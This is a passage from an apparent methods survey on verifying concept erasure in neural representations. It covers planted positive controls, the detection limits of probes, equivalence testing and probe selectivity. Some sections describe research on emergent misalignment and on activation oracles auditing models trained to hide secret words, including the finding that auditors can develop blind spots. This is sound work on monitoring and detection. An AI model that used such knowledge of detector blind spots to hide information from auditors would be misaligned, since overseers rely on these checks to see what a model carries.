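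The two views differ most on the weak signal that Samanta and colleagues found. If removal means full independence, the trees' score of 0.72 shows that the concept is still there. If removal is relative to what a network can compute, the answer depends on whether later layers could amplify a contribution about 80 times smaller than the original without amplifying everything around it. The noise test suggests that they often could not, but Samanta and colleagues did not choose the noise to match what occurs in real networks. To answer the question for a particular model, researchers would need to measure how much its representations normally vary in the directions that carry the signal.

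## How does a planted positive control test a detector?

A planted positive control is a signal of known size and form that researchers insert to check whether a detector can find it. The detector is the procedure that decides whether a concept is present, including the data, the probe, its training and the statistical test. A probe can score near chance either because the intervention removed the concept or because the detector is too insensitive to find it. If the detector also misses a planted signal, its failure to find a real signal of the same size and form is no evidence that the intervention removed it.

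Many researchers try to rule out insensitivity by using several kinds of probe. Simai and colleagues tested their erased representations with a small neural network, a support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour classifier, each trained from scratch. On their biography dataset, the accuracy of all three was within 3.1 percentage points of that from always guessing the most common gender. On another dataset, DIAL-Mention, guessing would be right 50.1% of the time, while the neural network reached 52.9%, the support vector machine 56.0% and the nearest-neighbour classifier 57.3%. The probes evidently differ in sensitivity, but the comparison doesn't show how strong a signal each of them needs. A planted signal can show this because its strength is known.

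### The protocol

A basic test plants a linear signal in the representations from after the intervention.

1. Decide in advance what counts as a detection, how often the detector may report a signal that isn't there, and how often it must find the plant. Common choices for the two rates are 5% and 80%.
2. Take the real representations from after the intervention and give each input a new random label z, which is +1 or −1.
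3. Choose a random direction u of length one and add αzu to each representation, where α is the size of the plant.
4. Run the entire detector on the result, including preprocessing and probe training.
5. Repeat with new labels, directions and data splits, and record how often the detector finds the signal.
6. Do the same for a range of sizes, including zero. The detection limit is the smallest size that the detector finds at the required rate.

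Fixing the criteria first prevents a researcher from enlarging a plant that the detector missed, or lowering the threshold until the detector finds it. The new labels are unrelated to the original concept, so any remaining trace of that concept cannot help the detector. The plant has to go in after the intervention because the eraser might otherwise remove it, and the experiment would then test the eraser instead of the detector.

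Step 4 includes every stage of the pipeline because any of them can lose the signal. For example, a pipeline might reduce 4,096 dimensions to the 50 in which the representations vary most. If the plant's direction is random, those 50 dimensions contain on average about 1.2% of its squared length, so a plant of size 2 shrinks to about 0.22 before it reaches the probe. A researcher who planted the signal after this stage would overestimate the detector's sensitivity.

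The significance test also has to include probe training. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, tested ways of using probes to detect whether a language model had seen a benchmark during training. A test that resampled the benchmark items without refitting the probe gave false alarms up to 9% of the time, compared with 2% in the same setting for a test that refitted the probe on shuffled labels.

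More repetitions give a more precise estimate of the detection rate. An observed rate of 80% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points with 20 repetitions and about 3 with 200. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026), which used 200 repetitions per setting in its simulations, cautions that zero detections do not prove a detection probability of zero. With zero detections in 200 repetitions, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

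A single strong planted signal checks little more than whether the code works. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026), which compares language models with brain recordings, therefore used one strong signal to verify its implementation and signals of varying strength to estimate detection rates. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026) shows why a power calculation is also needed. Its physiological experiment found no effect in individual participants, even though its positive controls passed. The researchers then calculated that 30 trials per person were too few to reveal any plausible effect.

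### Controls with known answers

A detector that distinguishes relocation, nonlinear encoding and erasure needs a test case for each. The four controls below have known right answers.

| Control | How to make it | Refitted linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak linear signal | Add αzu to the edited representations | Above chance | Above chance | Present |
| Known rotation | Multiply the original representations by a rotation matrix | As accurate as before | As accurate as before | Relocated |
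| Product code | Add a random sign s along one random direction and s·z along another | At chance | Above chance | Present in nonlinear form |
| Independent label | Shuffle the labels among the inputs | At chance | At chance | Erased |

The rotation control starts from the original representations because they are known to contain the concept. In 4,096 dimensions, a random rotation typically leaves a cosine of about 0.016 between the concept's old and new directions, so a frozen probe picks up almost none of the concept's signal. A detector that relies on the frozen probe will wrongly report erasure. Smaller rotations are also useful because the frozen probe may lose very little accuracy after a 30° rotation, and a detector that checks for relocation only when the frozen probe fails will then miss the change.

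Rotation can also reveal that a nonlinear probe depends on the coordinate system. Decision trees, for example, split the data on one coordinate at a time. If a concept lies along one coordinate, a tree can detect it with a single split, but after a rotation it may need many splits across many coordinates. A tree-based detector might therefore indicate that a rotation destroyed information, although a rotation cannot do so.

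The product code tests whether the nonlinear probe works. It encodes the concept in the product of two signs, neither of which reveals the concept alone, so a detector with only linear probes will wrongly report erasure. The researcher should plant the code in many dimensions at several sizes, because a probe that learns it easily in two dimensions may never learn it in 4,096.

Shuffled labels test for the opposite mistake, which is finding a concept in representations that contain nothing about it. With shuffled labels, the detector should report a signal no more often than the rate fixed in advance. Vectors from the same text have to share a label after shuffling. Otherwise the shuffled data lack a dependence that the real data have, and the false-alarm rate may look lower than it is.

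This error can be very large. In one design Braun tested, the false-alarm rate ranged from 3% to 99%, depending on the size of the researcher's own control set. At the upper end, the detector would have passed any test with a planted signal, because it reported a signal almost every time, even when there was none.

### How small a signal can a probe find?

For a simple probe, the expected accuracy on a planted signal follows from a short calculation. Suppose that both labels are equally common and each representation is

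h = αzu + e

where e is Gaussian noise, independent across d dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. A probe that knew the direction u would compute u·h. This score has a mean of α or −α and a standard deviation of 1, so the probe's accuracy would be Φ(α), where Φ is again the normal distribution function.

A real probe has to estimate the direction from n training examples. The difference-of-means probe uses half the difference between the two class means as its weight vector w. Each class mean is an average over n/2 examples, so its noise has a variance of 2/n in every coordinate. Half the difference between two such means has a noise variance of ¼ · (2/n + 2/n) = 1/n, which gives

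w = αu + g/√n

where g is a vector of d independent standard normal numbers.

The probe then scores a new input with z = +1. The average score is w·(αu), which is approximately α². The noise in w contributes only through its component along u, and this is usually small. The standard deviation of the score is the length of w, because the noise in h has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The squared length of w is about α² + d/n, since the planted signal contributes α² and each of the d coordinates contributes noise of 1/n. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives

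accuracy ≈ Φ(α² / √(α² + d/n))

*High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (2015) derives the same expression as a limit in which d and n grow in proportion.

The signal lies in one direction, but the estimation errors add up over all d dimensions. *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009) cites a related finding by Fan and Fan that accumulated noise can make this kind of classifier no better than random guessing unless the signal is extremely strong.

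The table gives the formula's predictions for 4,096 dimensions, a common size for language models.

| Size of plant, α | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples | 100,000 examples | Known direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 51% | 54% | 58% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 62% | 68% | 69% |
| 1 | 67% | 80% | 84% | 84% |
| 2 | 92% | 97% | 98% | 98% |

With α = 0.5 and 1,000 examples, the fitted direction is typically about 76° from the true one, and the probe reaches only 55% accuracy, although the best possible accuracy from these representations is 69%. With 100,000 examples, the angle falls to about 22° and the accuracy rises to 68%.

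To turn these accuracies into a detection limit, suppose the researcher tests each probe on another 1,000 inputs. A probe at chance scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so it exceeds 52.6% in about 5% of tests. With 52.6% as the threshold, a probe needs a true accuracy of about 53.9% to pass 80% of the time. A probe trained on 1,000 examples reaches that accuracy when the planted signal has size 0.45, so this is the detection limit. A probe that used the exact planted direction would score 67% on the same signal.

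At α = 0.25, the detector would find the plant in only about 19% of attempts, compared with about 92% at α = 0.5. With 100,000 training examples, the detection limit falls from 0.45 to about 0.16. When estimation noise dominates, the limit is roughly proportional to the fourth root of d/n, so halving it takes about 16 times as many training examples.

Simulations in *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* also show how the number of input features affects detection. A signal's strength is the amount by which it reduces a probe's log-loss, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). With 10,000 examples, an upper bound on the detection rate reached 80% at 0.0030 nats for probes with 8 input features and at 0.0049 nats for probes with 22. The true detection rate may be below this bound, so detecting a signal 80% of the time may require a stronger signal than these figures.

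Real representations have more noise in some directions than in others, which can change the result considerably. Suppose that 1% of the 4,096 directions have a standard deviation of 10 and the rest have a standard deviation of 1. For a plant of size 0.5 in a random direction, the more general formula in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* predicts that the difference-of-means probe will get 55% accuracy with 100,000 examples, instead of the 68% it would get with equal noise, because estimation errors in the few high-variance directions overwhelm the signal. Linear discriminant analysis, which corrects for the covariance of the data, would still get about 67%.

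Correcting for covariance can lower a probe's accuracy, because the probe also has to estimate the covariance. With equal noise and 5,000 examples, linear discriminant analysis gets 54% on the plant of size 0.5, while the simpler probe gets 60%. Linear discriminant analysis in its basic form also needs more examples than dimensions. The formulas are therefore useful for planning an experiment, but the detection limit for a particular model has to be measured with plants in that model's own representations.

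Nonlinear plants need a separate detection limit. In 4,096 dimensions there are about 8.4 million squares and products of coordinates, and a quadratic probe has to find the useful combination among them. Suppose both parts of a product code have size 1 in unit noise. The same calculation, applied to the difference between the class covariance matrices, predicts about 54% accuracy with 100,000 examples. A probe that knew the two directions would get 73%, and the linear probe gets 84% on a linear plant of size 1. A researcher who measured only the linear detection limit would greatly overestimate the chance of finding a concept encoded as a product.

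### Two studies that calibrated their detectors

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) used planted controls to support a claim that something is absent. In emergent misalignment, training a language model on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. One explanation predicts that the model's weights have directions along which its predictions barely change at first, so training can easily move the model along them.

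Nadaf looked for such flat directions by moving the weights a distance ε along a direction and measuring how far the model's predictions diverged from the original ones. For small ε, the divergence grows roughly as ε^β, where β is 2 for an ordinary direction and larger for a flat one. Nadaf required the estimator to pass three controls before looking at the directions of interest.

| Control | Required exponent | Measured exponent |
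|---|---|---|
| Random directions in the model's weights | 1.6 to 2.4 | 2.002 |
| Planted curve that grows as ε⁴ | Above 3 | 4.00 |
| Planted curve that grows as ε² | About 2 | 2.00 |

The directions of interest then had an exponent of 2.001, and Nadaf concluded that they were not flat. Without the ε⁴ curve, a reader might suspect that the estimator returns 2 for everything.

However, the planted curves tested only the final step, which fits an exponent to a list of numbers. Nadaf says in one appendix that these curves never involved the model, but in another describes the planted controls as running on the real model. Only the random directions went through the whole procedure, and their correct exponent was 2, the same as the eventual finding, so no control showed that the whole procedure could return any other value.

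A stronger control would have moved the weights by ε² instead of ε along an ordinary direction. For small movements, the divergence would then grow as ε⁴, so the whole procedure should return an exponent of about 4.

Another measurement in the same study, which estimated the size of the region where the model's predictions stay nearly the same, failed a control. On its scale, an ordinary set of eight directions should give 4 and a completely flat set 0. The directions of interest gave 0.00057, which could have been mistaken for extreme flatness without the control. The random directions gave an even lower value, 0.000057, so the measurement was almost zero whether or not there was reason to expect flatness. Nadaf therefore did not rely on its absolute value.

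*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* comes closer to the full protocol. Its networks were small transformers trained on modular addition, which here means adding two numbers and giving the remainder after division by 97. The study tested whether fifteen measurements of a partly trained network, such as properties of its weights and gradients, help find a network from a different training run that will respond the same way to a temporary change in training.

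The measurements appeared to improve the matches by 16.1%. But when the study shuffled the relevant part of the measurements between training runs, 30% of these placebo versions did at least as well. The apparent improvement could therefore have been due to chance or to information that the shuffling preserved.

To find out what this test could have detected, the study computed a signal from the networks' true responses and added it to all fifteen measurements. It reran the whole analysis, including the placebo comparison, with signal strengths of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. A strength of 1 equals the standard deviation of the part of each measurement that the networks' losses and weight size did not predict. At a strength of 0.5, the placebo versions still did at least as well about 20% of the time. This fell to 1.6% at a strength of 1 and stayed there for stronger signals.

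The improvement did not rise steadily with the strength of the added signal. It was 14.2% at a strength of 0.25, lower than with no added signal, and 27.2% at a strength of 1. The study tested no strengths between 0.5 and 1, so the detection limit could be anywhere in that range.

The study also measured the real signal in the same way as the planted one. At the first strength the test detected, the planted signal was 0.710, about 7.7 times the real signal's 0.092. The test was therefore not sensitive enough to rule out a real signal of the measured size. This detection limit applies only to linear signals present in all fifteen measurements, and a signal in just one of them might have been harder to find.

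Neither study tests concept erasure. There seems to be no published erasure experiment that adds signals of increasing size to the edited representations and reports which ones its probes detect. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* comes closest. It injected the average difference between activations with and without a concept into diffusion models that had supposedly lost that concept, and compared the effect with that of a random control. For each audit, it tried seven strengths from 0.5 to 32 and used the one with the highest average detector score on validation images. This is reasonable for testing whether a model can still generate the concept, but measuring a detection limit requires finding the weakest signal that the detector picks up.

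### Is a plant easier to find than a natural concept?

The main objection to planted controls is that an artificial signal may be easier to find than a concept that the network learned by itself. If so, the detection limit measured with planted signals is lower than the limit for learned concepts.

This can happen even with a plant in a random direction. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in half of the directions and 0.1 in the other half. A random direction has components in both halves, and an ideal probe can rely mostly on the less noisy ones. The probe's accuracy would be above 99.9% for a plant of size 0.5, but only 69% for a natural concept of the same size that lies entirely in the noisier half.

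Samanta and colleagues found a difference of this kind in their small networks. When they imposed the features' directions, restoring the output's bias brought the suppressed feature's AUROC back to about 0.82. In 30 networks that had learned their own encodings, restoring the bias raised the AUROC only from 0.540 to 0.658. The feature was slightly harder to detect in these networks even before suppression (0.795 compared with 0.853), but this explains only part of the difference. Testing bias restoration only on the imposed arrangement would therefore have overstated how well it works in networks that learn their own encodings.

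Braun had a similar problem with simulated data. There, the final version of the contamination test controlled its false-alarm rate and detected 80% of planted effects of about one to two points of probe accuracy. But on real language models, a correction for differences between the two sets of texts varied too much. Across four audits, its standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the distribution the test used to judge significance. After Braun accounted for this, the one apparently significant result changed from p = 0.0075 to p = 0.0745.

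The simulations had missed this problem because they gave the correction the exact property by which the texts differed, whereas with real text the correction had only an approximation of that property. Planting artificial signals in real representations avoids part of this difficulty because the noise is real.

One response is to plant signals that differ in form. A signal might shift every input by 0.5, or shift 10% of the inputs by 5. The class means differ by the same amount in both cases, but even an ideal probe gets only about 55% in the second, because it is at chance on the other 90% of inputs. Signals can also be concentrated in one coordinate or spread over many, which matters for probes that select individual coordinates.

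*Finite-Sample Calibration and Power Benchmarks in Two-Sample Random-Integration Tests* (2026) compared such signals in simulations based on gene-expression data, with 256 measurements and only 11 pairs of samples. In one setting, one test detected a signal in a single coordinate 39.0% of the time and another detected it 10.0% of the time. For a diffuse signal with the same total energy, the rates were 10.4% and 8.0%. The noise also differed, so the comparison is not exact, but it shows that a signal's total energy is not enough to predict whether a test will detect it.

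Researchers can also match the plant's variance to that of the natural concept. They can measure the distance between the class means before the intervention, relative to the spread within each class, and choose plants with fixed fractions of that separation. The plants should lie in directions where the representations vary about as much as they did along the original concept. In the example with two noise levels, this would put the plant in the noisier half and remove its unfair advantage.

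A planted signal needs to match the real one in more than vector length. *Latent Introspection* (2026) injected concept vectors into a language model's activations and tested whether the model would report the injection. It also injected random noise vectors of the same length. In the condition where noise had its largest effect, it raised the probability of answering "yes" by 10.9 percentage points, and the concept vectors raised it by 45.1. The noise was harder to detect, perhaps because the model's later layers respond to directions they normally use. A planted signal can therefore make a detector look worse than it is, as well as better.

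A researcher with the pre-intervention representations can also build the planted signal from the concept itself. If h is the original vector and h' the edited one, then h' + λ(h − h') undoes a fraction λ of the edit. When the edit is a linear deletion, this restores a weaker version of the deleted signal, which still varies naturally from input to input. Because this test uses the original labels, the result at λ = 0 may already reflect signal that the edit left behind. The test also covers only the form of the concept that the eraser targeted, which may not be the form that survived.

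Networks trained on known features allow a more realistic test because the encoding is learned rather than designed, yet the right answer is still known. In 1,200 training runs, Samanta and colleagues let the encoder learn its own directions and varied how often features A and B occurred together. The two features ended up in nearly opposite directions in 5% of runs when they occurred independently, and in 48% when they were least likely to occur together.

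These networks are very small, so they may not produce the encodings that a large language model would. Researchers could reduce this gap by training larger networks on data with known features, although the concepts would still be simpler than something like deception. For a concept in a real language model, the closest available substitute is to plant several forms at matched variance and report the detection limit for each.

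## What can be concluded when the detector finds nothing?

When a detector finds nothing, the concept is less likely to be present, and how much less depends on how often the detector would find it if it were there. Failed probes can't prove that the representation carries no information about the concept, however many are tried, although a single probe that works on new inputs proves that it carries some.

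### Why a success proves more than a failure

Suppose that a concept has two equally common values, so its entropy is 1 bit, and that a probe predicts it correctly on a fraction a of new inputs. If the probe always gives its predicted label a probability of a, its average log-loss is

H(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

Subtracting this loss from the entropy gives the lower bound of Pimentel and colleagues on the mutual information:

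I(C; R) ≥ 1 − H(a)

A probe accuracy of 69.1% therefore means that the representation carries at least 0.11 bits of information. An ideal probe reaches this accuracy on a planted signal of size 0.5 in unit noise, where the representation actually carries about 0.16 bits. The bound is lower because accuracy does not reflect that some inputs are easier to classify than others.

The bound uses the probe's true accuracy, which researchers can only estimate. If an accuracy of 69.1% was measured on 1,000 test inputs, the true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 66.7%, which gives a bound of 0.08 bits. When the classes are unequal in size, the concept's entropy replaces the 1 in the bound. If 90% of the inputs are singular, 90% accuracy on grammatical number doesn't show that the representation contains any information about number, because always answering "singular" is just as accurate.

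A probe with 50% accuracy gives a lower bound of zero on the information, which holds for every representation, and it gives no upper bound. In the earlier example, where the concept is stored as the product of two signs, logistic regression stays at chance even though the representation contains the full bit of information about the concept.

In *Before the Choice* (2026), researchers trained a probe to read what they call the unchosen state from a language model's activations. The probe stayed near chance, although the experiment met its preregistered sample requirements with 293 pairs of examples from 200 families. The researchers concluded that either the activations did not make the state accessible or the probe could not read it. Meeting a planned sample size can't settle which explanation is right unless the researchers also know how strong a signal must be for the probe to detect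 it with that many examples.

### How much a negative result changes the odds

Let p be the probability that the detector finds the concept when it is present, and f the probability of a false alarm when it is absent. If both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(present | nothing found) = (1 − p) / ((1 − p) + (1 − f))

The table uses a false-alarm rate of 5%. The last column starts from a 90% chance that the concept is still present, which might suit an edit that deletes only one direction.

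| How often the detector finds the concept | Chance it remains, starting from 50% | Chance it remains, starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 46% | 88% |
| 50% | 34% | 83% |
| 80% | 17% | 65% |
| 90% | 10% | 49% |
| 99% | 1% | 9% |

A negative result from the detector in the first row is almost useless, but a positive result is still useful because it raises the probability that the information is present from 50% to 80%.

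A negative result can be good evidence against a strong signal but poor evidence against a weak one, because the detection rate depends on the signal's strength. With 1,000 training examples, the detector in the earlier example found planted signals of size 0.5 about 92% of the time and those of size 0.25 about 19% of the time. If a signal of a given size was as likely to be present as absent before the test, the chance that it is present after a negative result is 8% for size 0.5 and 46% for size 0.25.

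Running more probes helps less than you might expect. If five independent tests each found the concept 20% of the time when it was present, they would all miss it only 33% of the time, and five negative results would reduce a 50% chance that it is still there to 30%. But five linear probes trained on the same vectors and labels are not independent. They will probably all miss the concept if the sample is too small or the token position is wrong, and they will all miss it if it is in a product code, however much data they have. If the probes always agree, five negative results provide no more evidence than one, and the chance falls only to 46%.

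Using several probes also produces more false alarms. Five independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, give at least one false alarm 23% of the time. Researchers can run the whole set of probes on planted signals to measure its detection rate, and on shuffled labels to measure its false-alarm rate. In both cases, they count how often at least one probe gives a positive result.

Test inputs can also depend on each other. If a test set contains ten vectors from each of 100 texts, and the probe's errors within a text have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 vectors are equivalent to only about 182 independent inputs. Nadaf acknowledges a related limitation in the study of emergent misalignment, where one conclusion that an effect is absent treats each probe as a separate unit. The study's other conclusions of this kind group results by prompt.

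### Showing that a signal is small

A result that is not significantly above chance can be compatible with a large signal. Suppose a probe gets 54% on 100 test inputs. This is not significant, but the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its accuracy is about 62%. Another probe gets 51% on 10,000 inputs, which is significantly above chance, but its upper bound is only 51.8%. The second experiment gives much better evidence that the signal is small.

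*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which audits claims that compressed models perform as well as the originals, warns that a non-significant result often means only that the test lacked the resolution to detect a difference. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), by contrast, had more than 11,000 paired trials, enough for even a trivial effect to differ significantly from chance, so it used an equivalence test instead.

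An equivalence test starts from a margin δ, the largest effect that would be too small to matter. For an AUC, the standard procedure runs two one-sided tests:

1. Test whether the data rule out an AUC of 0.5 + δ or more.
2. Test whether they rule out an AUC of 0.5 − δ or less.

If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the researcher can conclude that the AUC is within δ of chance. Both tests succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. The test against the lower bound matters because an AUC of 0.30 is as informative as one of 0.70: reversing the probe's predictions turns one into the other.

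*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) used this procedure to compare linear and nonlinear probes across ten models, with a margin of 0.03 on its measure of probe performance. The same comparison, run after an edit, could support a claim that a nonlinear probe adds almost nothing over a linear one.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* did not choose a margin in advance. It reported the smallest margin that the data could support, which for an AUC above 0.5 is

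δ = AUC − 0.5 + 1.645 × SE

where SE is the standard error. An AUC of 0.51 with a standard error of 0.01 gives a margin of 0.026, so the data rule out an AUC above 0.526.

Deriving the margin from the data avoids an arbitrary choice, but the margin may be too wide to be useful. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such margins exclusion bounds because they show which effects the data rule out, not that the remaining effects are negligible. It treats one of its own replications as inconclusive because the bound was 0.427. A claim of equivalence needs a margin based on how large an effect would have to be to matter in practice.

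*Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026), which tests whether two distributions are nearly the same, proposes setting the margin at the detection limit, the smallest effect that the test can detect with a chosen power. A less sensitive test then gets a wider margin, so for a removal claim it is better to fix the margin first and then check that the detection limit is below it. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) develops tests for cases where researchers need to choose the margin after seeing the results.

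Another common measure of sensitivity is the minimum detectable effect, the smallest effect that the test would find 80% of the time. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, this is about 2.8 standard errors. Nadaf treats a non-significant result as evidence against only effects larger than this minimum. In one case, the confidence interval ran from −0.334 to 0.139 standard deviations and the minimum detectable effect was 0.335. Nadaf concluded that any effect was smaller than 0.4 standard deviations with that probe and sample size.

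A better probe could exceed the upper bound on a given probe's accuracy. Suppose a difference-of-means probe, trained on 1,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions, has an accuracy of at most 52.6%. By the formula for planted signals, the representations could still contain a linear signal that someone who knew its direction could read with 64% accuracy. With 100,000 training examples and the same upper bound, that figure would be 55%. Confidence intervals usually account for the number of test inputs but not for how well the probe has learned, so researchers also need the planted signals.

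### What the detection limit depends on

A detection limit applies only to the conditions under which researchers measured it. Changing any of the following can make the same concept easier or harder to find.

| Condition | How it can hide a concept |
|---|---|
| Sample size | With few training examples, the probe learns the wrong direction; with few test inputs, a small advantage looks like chance |
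| Dimension | Estimation errors add up over more coordinates |
| Label noise | Wrong labels blur the difference between the classes |
| Layer | The concept may be linear at one layer and nonlinear at the next |
| Token position | The concept may be in the vector for an earlier word |
| Probe class | A linear probe cannot read a product of two coordinates |
| Regularisation | Penalising large weights can hide a signal in a direction that hardly varies |
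| Shift in the data | A direction learned on one kind of text may work poorly on another |

If a random 10% of the labels are wrong, the measured difference between the class means shrinks by 20%, and a probe needs about 1.6 times as many training examples to find a weak signal. The same error rate in the test set makes a probe that is 69.1% accurate appear to be 65.3% accurate.

A more flexible probe can be less sensitive, because it has more parameters to fit. In one comparison by Jiang, a probe with a hidden layer scored 0.525 where a linear probe scored 0.560, although in other networks the nonlinear probe did slightly better. The fitting method can matter as much as the type of probe. For example, after LEACE, a ridge probe found information that a gradient-trained probe missed.

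### When the probe learns the task itself

A flexible probe can also make a successful edit look like a failure. Suppose an edit removes part of speech from a representation but leaves enough information to identify each word. The probe can memorise that "dog" is a noun and "eat" is a verb. It will then predict part of speech accurately, even if nothing in the edited representation marks nouns as a group.

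*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured how easily probes do this. Its control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same one wherever the word occurs, so a probe can learn the labels only by memorising them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table shows the paper's results for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model.

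| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random parts of speech | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One large hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One small hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained only 0.1 points on the real task but 21.6 on the random one. Making its hidden layer smaller reduced memorisation while barely hurting performance on the real task. Dropout, a popular form of regularisation that randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, did not reliably help.

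Memorisation can also distort comparisons between representations. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but its selectivity was higher (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy fell because words are harder to identify from the second layer, not because that layer represents part of speech less well. A small fall in accuracy after an edit could have the same explanation.

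Shuffling the labels among individual inputs breaks even the link between a word and its label, so memorising words no longer helps. If a probe still beats the base rate on new inputs, there is probably a leak between the training and test data or a mistake in the significance test. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) counts a probe as successful only if its accuracy is at least 5% higher than that of probes trained on shuffled labels and the difference is significant. The 5% minimum prevents a tiny difference from counting as a success just because the sample is large.

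*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows how to design controls for a particular shortcut. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the answer when the researchers insert it into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position alone. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 of the main probes had learned more than position, because each had a higher AUC than its counterpart trained on the shuffled labels, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

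#### The dispute over selectivity

Pimentel and colleagues agree that probes need a baseline but reject selectivity as a way to choose them. They argue that if a probe can predict part of speech from a representation, the representation contains that information, whether or not the probe "learned the task". They also object to penalising memorisation, since learning a language involves memorising words. In their view, the control task is unnatural because it gives each word only one label, whereas "love" can be a noun or a verb. They add that a simple lookup table would be the best way to solve the control task.

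They propose a control function instead, which reduces the representation to something simpler, such as the identity of the word. The gain is how much more information the full representation has than this simpler version. For English, they estimated that BERT had 0.16 bits more information about part of speech than a fixed vector for each word, and 0.55 bits more about grammatical relations between words.

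*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises another difficulty, because success on random labels may not come from the probe alone. Its probe, which uses prompts to get a language model to state the linguistic label, scored 74.48% on a control task with random parts of speech. That made it the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, but another experiment in the paper suggested the opposite. If success came from the probe alone, the probe should be able to learn the random labels from any representations. Success may instead depend on how clearly the representation identifies each word.

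Low selectivity is no reason to discount a probe's failure as evidence of removal. If a probe that can memorise thousands of random labels still cannot detect the concept, its failure is stronger evidence than that of a linear probe trained on the same amount of data. Selectivity matters more when a probe succeeds and researchers want to know what it has detected. They can also test the probe on words that did not appear in training. Memorised labels don't help with those words, so success indicates a more general pattern.

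### Measuring how hard the concept is to learn

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure both how well a probe works and how much it has to learn. They imagine a sender who knows the labels and has to transmit them in as few bits as possible to a receiver who has only the representations.

In the simpler of their two methods, the online code, the sender transmits the first few labels without any compression. Both sides train the same probe on those labels and use its predictions to compress the next batch. They then retrain on everything sent so far and repeat. If the first t₁ of n labels have K equally likely values, the total length is

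L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | representation, labels in earlier batches)

where the sum runs over the remaining labels. A probe that learns from a few examples starts saving bits early, which makes the total shorter.

For example, suppose there are 10,000 binary labels and a probe eventually reaches 90% accuracy on either of two representations. Once it reaches that accuracy, each label takes about 0.47 bits to encode. If the probe needs 100 examples to get there on the first representation and is at chance until then, the total is about 4,700 bits. If it needs 6,400 examples on the second, the total is about 8,100 bits. The information is much harder to learn from the second representation, even though the final accuracy is the same.

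Voita and Titov used this method on Hewitt and Liang's tasks. In ELMo's word embeddings, below its first layer, the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the random labels took 302 kilobits to transmit and the real ones 173. Accuracy ranked the two tasks in the wrong order in eight of ten probe settings, while description length ranked them correctly in all ten. Their other method, which counts the bits needed to transmit the probe's weights, gave similar results.

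An edit can leave a refitted probe's final accuracy unchanged but increase the description length, which would suggest that the concept is still present but harder to extract. Voita and Titov note that the expected saving can never exceed the mutual information, so compressing the labels proves that some information is present, but failing to compress them does not prove that there is none.

### A detector that cannot report one concept

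An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations. An auditor might ask it what a model is hiding, without training a separate probe for each possible secret. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that an oracle can lose the ability to report one particular concept.

Bersia and Gaintseva trained copies of the language model Qwen3-8B to keep one of five secret words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. Some copies gave hints without saying the word. They then trained one oracle on the original model's activations and others on the activations of copies with a secret. The oracle trained on the "leaf" copy became worse at finding "leaf", although they had expected it to become especially good at this. The table gives the results for copies that gave hints and were trained only on examples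 of this game.

| Oracle's training activations came from | How often it named the secret word |
|---|---|
| The original model | 94% |
| A copy with a different secret word | 71% |
| A copy with the same secret word | 35% |

The oracle's own representations still contained information about the word. When the copies gave hints, linear probes on a late layer of these oracles identified the secret word about 93% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the oracle's output layer often ranked the word far down its vocabulary. For the "leaf" copy, the median rank of "leaf" was 3 in the oracle trained on the original model and 8,788 in the one trained on the "leaf" copy. Undoing the oracle's extra training in layers 18 to 23 did the most to restore the word's probability.

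The probes might have learned partly to recognise individual copies rather than the secret word, because the training and test sets contained activations from the same copies. Their accuracy was also only 60% to 69% when the copies answered unrelated questions, such as arithmetic problems. But the main conclusion does not depend on the probes, because the oracle trained on the original model could usually name the word from the same copies' activations. The experiment covers one language model and five words, so it does not show how common such blind spots are.

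Ordinary positive controls could easily miss this problem. When Bersia and Gaintseva trained copies with two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" oracles gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf", and the "moon" oracles did the reverse. Someone who tested a "leaf" oracle only on "moon" would overestimate its ability to find "leaf". If the false-alarm rate were 5% and the word were equally likely to be present or absent before the test, the 71% detection rate for other words would suggest a 23% chance that the word was present despite a negative result. The correct figure, using the 35% detection rate for the word itself, would be 41%. The controls therefore need to include the concept in question, not just signals of similar strength.

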